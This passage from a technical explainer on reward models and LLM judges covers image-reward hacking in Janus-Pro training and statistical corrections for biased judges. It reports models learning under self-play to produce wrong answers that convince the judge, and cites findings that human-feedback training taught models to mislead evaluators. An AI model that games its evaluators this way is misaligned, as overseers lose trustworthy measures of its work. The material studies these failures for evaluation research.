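The researchers removed most of the correlation between predicted attractiveness and the scores by subtracting an amount based on that prediction. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, the correlation with HPSv3 scores fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They didn't train a generator on the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether training would shift its images toward some other feature that raises the scores. Length corrections for text suggest that it might.

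### Training Janus-Pro on HPS

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open model that makes images, separately on three rewards and tracked it during training to see what each one encouraged. The rewards were HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, and a model that judges whether an image matches its prompt. They also trained it on HPS and Grounding DINO together.

With HPS as the reward, the HPS and LAION scores rose, while the scores for correct objects and for matching the prompt fell. The pictures had vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours. Shortly after 1,200 steps, the scores began to collapse. Using the object detector as the reward had the opposite effect. It led to simple scenes with the requested objects in plain view, and the scores for human preference and image quality fell.

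All four versions also drew malformed things, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the scorers detect such defects, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly defective image for the same prompt. Accuracy in the table counts a tie as half correct.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
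|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did no better than guessing, since guessing would usually score within 7 points of 50%. The LAION predictor and MANIQA, a no-reference metric used in restoration, did somewhat worse. The defective images may also have been more colourful or more detailed, but the study didn't test this.

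ArtifactReward is the researchers' own defect detector. It asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and calculates

score = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The researchers tuned the question rather than retraining the model. A program repeatedly showed a language model the cases where the current question produced the wrong answer, had it revise the question, and kept the versions that worked best on about 200 labelled images. The final question includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic effects, which should reduce the risk of penalising surreal pictures.

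### Why a second reward helped only partly

Training on HPS and the object detector together gave steadier gains than either reward alone, but the pictures were still over-saturated and malformed. The formula from the section on length growth helps explain why. Training shifts a feature F by Cov(r, F)/β, and for a sum of two rewards,

Cov(r₁ + r₂, F) = Cov(r₁, F) + Cov(r₂, F).

A second reward cancels a bias only if it favours the opposite. HPS favours strong colours, while an object detector's score should depend little on colour as long as the detector can recognise the object. Adding the detector's score as a reward therefore leaves most of the pressure towards saturation in place. Hong and colleagues also observed that joint training still favoured raising HPS.

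Both rewards overlook defects. The object detector gave the two images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. If HPS is equally accurate on all pairs, a combined judge that used the object detector when its scores differed and HPS otherwise would be right in about 46 + 0.53 × 143 ≈ 122 cases, or 60%. That is hardly better than the object detector alone, and worse than ImageReward.

A reward that does respond to defects made a larger difference. The next table shows results on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the pictures. Higher scores are better, and "consistency" means agreement with the prompt.

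| Janus-Pro version | Reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | none | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1 billion | HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1 billion | HPS + object detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| 1 billion | HPS + defect detector | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7 billion | none | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7 billion | HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
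| 7 billion | HPS + object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| 7 billion | HPS + defect detector | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

HPS training made the larger model's pictures less realistic, as one would expect from the saturated colours, but it improved the smaller model on all three measures, including realism. A weak model may gain enough from any reasonable reward to outweigh the bias.

Adding the defect detector to HPS raised realism at both sizes. It also lowered the aesthetic score, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. An LLM judge gave all these grades, so human ratings of the trained models' pictures would be better evidence.

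### Average taste as a default

The prompt "a dog on a beach" doesn't specify a style, so the program has to choose one. Most people would probably prefer a bright, sharp picture to a murky one. Guo and colleagues accept that a program may reasonably follow general preferences by default, but they object when it continues to do so after the user has asked for something else.

An invented example shows both sides. Two users rate three pictures from 0 to 10:

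| Picture | User 1 | User 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photograph | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Minimalist drawing | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Polished compromise | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the program can show only one picture and doesn't know who is asking, the compromise is the best choice. But it is neither user's favourite, and if User 2 asks for a minimalist drawing, the compromise scores 3 points lower than what they asked for. Krea similarly argued in its 2025 post that mixing different tastes in the training data produces a style that fully satisfies nobody. A program that can show two pictures can give both users a 10 by showing one of each style, but not if training has made all its pictures alike.

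The default therefore justifies rewarding general appeal when the prompt leaves the style open. It doesn't justify HPSv3 scoring a happy face above the angry one the prompt asked for, or PixArt-α drawing attractive faces when the prompt asked for an unattractive one.

*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* objects even to the default, because taste changes. A reward model trained on the taste of Paris in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* low, though later generations admired it. This is a good reason not to let such a score decide which pictures enter a training set, where it could remove unusual styles altogether. The objection matters less for a user who only wants a pleasant picture of a dog.

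## Correcting a judge with human ratings

A few hundred human ratings can show how often a judge is wrong and in which direction, and simple formulas can then correct its average score. The correction holds only while the judge makes the same mistakes at the same rates, and training a model on its scores changes those rates. People share some of the judge's biases, so their ratings don't correct those.

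### Agreement and the direction of mistakes

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers and prefer the longer answer in half of them. Two invented judges then compare the same pairs.

| | Judge 1 picks longer | Judge 1 picks shorter | Judge 2 picks longer | Judge 2 picks shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer the longer answer | 40 | 10 | 49 | 1 |
| People prefer the shorter answer | 10 | 40 | 19 | 31 |
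| Total | 50 | 50 | 68 | 32 |

Both judges agree with people on 80 of 100 pairs. Judge 1's mistakes favour the longer answer as often as the shorter one, so it picks the longer answer as often as people do. Of Judge 2's 20 mistakes, 19 favour the longer answer. If one model wrote all the longer answers, Judge 2 would give it a win rate of 68%, while people would give it 50%.

Many studies report Cohen's kappa instead of raw agreement, because two raters can agree often by luck. Its formula is

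κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept the same overall mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. If people accept 90% of answers, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time, but p_e is also 0.9, so κ is 0. Kappa still can't tell the two judges in the table apart. For Judge 2, p_e = 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.5, which gives κ = 0.6, and Judge 1 has the same value. Only the full table of counts shows the bias.

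A grader whose errors lean in one direction can change which method a developer picks. Feng and colleagues used LLM graders, which could see reference answers, to compare ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence. When a grader scored on a five-point scale, its systematic errors moved the result away from the human one in 29 of 48 comparisons. When the same model only chose a category of error and a fixed table supplied the score, this happened in 4 of 48.

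Averaging a judge's repeated scores reduces random error but doesn't fix a bias. If a judge adds half a point to every long answer, its average scores for long answers will also be half a point too high. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), GPT-5.4 picked the best of four answers by scoring each one. Averaging eight scores per answer still raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, partly because ties, which counted as mistakes, became much rarer.

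### Correcting a pass rate

When a judge accepts or rejects single answers, human ratings give two error rates: the share of right answers it accepts (the true-positive rate) and the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false-positive rate). Rearranging the earlier formula for the pass rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. It works only if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). If the two acceptance rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the verdicts carry no information.

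The self-play experiment on school mathematics, which comes from Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows the correction working and then failing. Before training, the judge passed 71.6% of the answers. Its false-positive rate was 0.651 and its true-positive rate was 0.964, so the estimate is

(0.716 − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651) = 0.065 / 0.313 ≈ 0.21,

which matches the true accuracy. After training, the judge passed 93.8%. With the same error rates, the estimate becomes

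(0.938 − 0.651) / 0.313 ≈ 0.92,

but the true accuracy was 0.20. The formula attributes the whole rise in the pass rate to better answers, when the judge had in fact begun to accept far more wrong ones. Here the "corrected" figure is almost as wrong as the raw one, and someone who trusts the correction may believe it more.

Measuring the error rates again after training would be of limited help. In one of Zhou's runs, the judge after training accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and only 5.9 percentage points more of the right ones. The correction divides by this difference, 0.059, which multiplies every inaccuracy by about 17. Even the small mismatch of combining that run's error rates with the average pass rate of all three runs gives an estimate of 0.54.

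Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction stays accurate when a model's share of right answers changes, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same. The correction therefore still works for a model that makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds, but not for one that has learned to make mistakes that convince the judge. Training or best-of-N selection on the judge's scores favours such mistakes.

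### Using one model's error rates for another

A judge's error rates can also differ between two models that never trained on its verdicts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

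The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Fiedler recommends measuring this gap for every model before sharing a correction. This check is sensible but not sufficient. On mathematics questions, the gaps were larger and did not differ clearly between the models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically level.

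Correction is also difficult when the event is rare, because a few of the judge's errors on the human-rated sample can dominate the result. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. The researchers estimated its error rates from 164 pairs, where it correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it labelled 5% of a large set of pairs as similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2%, but it would be 4.6% if the sample had contained one false match instead of three.

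A low reported failure rate is weak evidence that the true rate is low if the judge misses most failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions with customers, the judge found only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If a judge caught a fifth of individual failures and raised no false alarms, a reported rate of 4% would mean a true rate of 20%. If it reported no failures at all, the true rate would be almost unknown without human checks.

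### When human ratings alone are better

If people have to rate some answers anyway, it is often better to skip the judge and report the share of answers that people accepted. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones, and 50% of a very large sample. The corrected accuracy is (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) ≈ 33%. If the judge's error rates are estimated from 100 right and 100 wrong answers, Lee and colleagues' confidence interval is about 21 percentage points wide. If people instead rate 200 random answers and the judge isn't used, the interval is about 13 points wide.

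The correction wastes information because it uses the human ratings only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the rated answers were right. Lee and colleagues worked out when it still beats using human ratings alone. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, its accuracy must be above about 85%, even with unlimited judged answers.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark. Votes on open-ended chat are hard to predict, partly because people disagree, so a judge may fail this test without being especially biased.

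### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for machine-learning predictions in general, makes better use of the ratings. It takes the judge's average over a large sample and subtracts the judge's average error in a small sample that people have also rated:

estimate = (judge's average, large sample) − (average of judge − human, small sample).

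Suppose a judge passes 72% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200 other answers, the judge passes 142 and human raters pass 120, so the judge's pass rate is too high by 22/200, or 11 percentage points. The corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 72 − 11 = 61%.

The precision depends mainly on how much the judge's error varies from answer to answer. If n is the size of the large sample, m the size of the small one and p the judge's pass rate, the variance of the estimate is

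p(1 − p)/n + Var(judge − human)/m.

A constant error would add no uncertainty, because subtracting it removes it. If the judge passed 26 answers that people rejected and rejected 4 that people passed in the sample of 200, the variance of the difference is 30/200 − 0.11² ≈ 0.138, and the margin of error is ±5.2 points. The 200 human ratings alone would give ±6.8 points, and it would take about 340 human ratings to match the precision of the judge-assisted estimate.

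The next table shows roughly how many human ratings each method needs when the true rate is near 60% and the number of judged answers is practically unlimited. The better judge in the last column disagrees with people on 5% of answers and overestimates the true rate by 3 points.

| Margin of error | Human ratings alone | With the judge above | With the better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 370 | 210 | 75 |
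| ±3 points | 1,020 | 590 | 210 |
| ±2 points | 2,300 | 1,320 | 470 |

With a poor judge, the method can do worse than human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = (human average, small sample) + λ · (judge's average, large sample − judge's average, small sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. A program chooses λ from the data, and the value is close to zero when the judge's verdicts correlate only weakly with the human ratings.

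Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated only 10% of the votes as known, about 40 to 50 per pair of models, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% confidence intervals from the error-rate correction were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to be useful for estimating a win rate. Those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should.

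However, the judges may have contributed nothing to that result. By the standard formula, the same 40 to 50 votes would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide without a judge. On one pair of models, both judges were only slightly better than guessing. Prediction-powered inference protects against a bad judge, but it can't add information that the verdicts don't contain.

Its correction also stops being valid when the policy changes. Before self-play training, Zhou's judge overestimated accuracy by 51 points. Subtracting 51 points from the post-training pass rate of 93.8% gives 43%, which is closer than 92% but still more than twice the true accuracy. New human ratings of the trained model's answers would make the estimate unbiased again. But the judge by then accepted nearly every answer, so the original method would need about a quarter more human ratings than using human ratings alone.

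### Calibration within groups

A single correction can be right on average but wrong for every kind of answer. Suppose a judge says there is a 70% chance that people will prefer the longer of two answers, and half of the pairs differ greatly in length:

| Pairs | Judge's probability for the longer answer | People choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Great difference in length | 70% | 55% |
| Small difference in length | 70% | 85% |
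| All pairs | 70% | 70% |

The judge's probabilities match the human choices perfectly overall, but within the groups they are wrong by 15 points in opposite directions. Multicalibration requires the probabilities to match the human choices in many groups at once, at each level of the judge's confidence.

CaLLM, the method in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), applies this to LLM judges without retraining them. The judge compares two answers and gives the probability that people will prefer the first. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and CaLLM calculates the difference between the lists. A program trained on human choices then searches for regions of these differences where the judge is consistently overconfident or underconfident, and adjusts its probabilities there. The regions can overlap, and nobody has to define them in advance.

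The researchers tested CaLLM on five collections of human preferences, with Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the answer that people chose), fell by about 24%, so the stated probabilities improved too. The largest error within a group typically fell by 64% for groups based on the order of the answers, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Telling the program which answer was longer cut the length error by a further 32% on average.

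Part of this gain comes from learning from human choices, which most of the rival methods, including AlpacaEval's length control, did not use to correct the judge. But CaLLM also did better than methods that fitted one overall correction to the same human data, so using groups contributes to the gain too.

This correction needs far more data than the others in this section. The largest gains came on collections with tens of thousands of comparisons. On the smallest collection, which had 709 comparisons, it was no more accurate than the best rival, and errors of 12 to 13% remained for order and model family. A rare group would be even harder to correct for, because it has few examples to learn from.

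A correction based only on the score can't improve a judge's ranking. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested 17 ways of converting judges' scores on a five-point scale into human ones. Their own method matches positions in the two distributions. For example, if a judge gives 5 to its top 60% of answers and people give 4 or 5 to theirs, the method adjusts the judge's scores to match the human distribution as closely as a fixed conversion allows. Most methods brought the scores significantly closer to the human ones, but the median rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494.

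Most of these methods can't reverse the order of two answers, because they never turn a higher judge score into a lower corrected score. The corrected scores are useful for reporting an average, but the answer that wins a best-of-N selection will still be one that the judge scored highest. CaLLM can change the winner because it uses the answers as well as the score.

### Disagreement among human raters

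All these methods treat human ratings as the truth, but human raters disagree with each other. In the study by Feng and colleagues, two annotators disagreed on 44 of 400 answers to factual questions (κ = 0.74), even though they could look up the facts. People agree less on matters of preference, as Soumik's two annotators did on the markdown pairs.

Human errors can make a good judge look bad. If a perfect judge passes 20% of a large set of answers, and human raters misjudge 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, the raters will pass about 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. Prediction-powered inference would then shift the estimated pass rate from the correct 20% to about 26%.

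More raters help if their mistakes are independent. Taking the majority vote of three raters lowers the error rate in this example from 10% to 2.8%, and the estimate from 26% to about 22%. But a majority vote doesn't remove a mistake that most raters make for the same reason. A panel of similar LLM judges has this problem too, because its members accept the same wrong answers.

### Biases that people share with the judge

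A sample of ratings measures only part of a judge's total error:

judge − truth = (judge − people) + (people − truth).

The corrections remove only the bias that the raters don't share. Suppose two answers are equally good in each of 100 pairs, and both the judge and the raters choose the longer one 65 times. Compared with the human ratings, the judge shows no length bias, although by the stated standard it has a bias of +0.30 (0.65 − 0.35). CaLLM would likewise train a judge to reproduce the raters' preference for longer answers, and the judge's accuracy would rise because it is measured against the same raters.

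Several of the biases in earlier sections are of this kind. People who couldn't check an answer relied on confident wording, HelpSteer raters favoured predictable text, and people ranking faces for image quality favoured attractive ones. Zhou also cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that both people and preference models chose convincing answers over correct ones, and Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead their human evaluators. Raters in a hurry are probably more easily swayed by confident wording, since checking a claim takes longer than noticing that it sounds sure.

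Experts with time to check, such as the professional translators and physicians who reviewed other judges' verdicts, can reduce the second part of the error. The choice between experts and ordinary users is less clear for questions of taste. A photography expert may dislike a picture that most users would be happy with, and in that case a crowd of ordinary users is the better standard for a product meant for them.

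Expert ratings are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions rated by executives, notes that a second panel would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available. But new ratings are needed whenever a policy changes, so a developer may have to either rely on careful ratings of an old model or collect ratings of the current one hastily.

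When raters share a bias, it helps to give them a different task. In the study of translation length, for example, professionals confirmed that two versions were equally good before the metrics were tested on them. An answer key or a matched pair with a known difference also provides a standard that doesn't depend on a general impression of quality.

Even perfect raters miss faults that don't appear in the answers they rate. If a trick that fools the judge appears in 1 of 1,000 answers, a random sample of 200 will miss it 82% of the time, and training can then make it common. Like a fixed test set, ratings of the starting policy can't show which such trick the trained policy will adopt. People who each rate a single answer also can't notice that a model repeats itself across answers.
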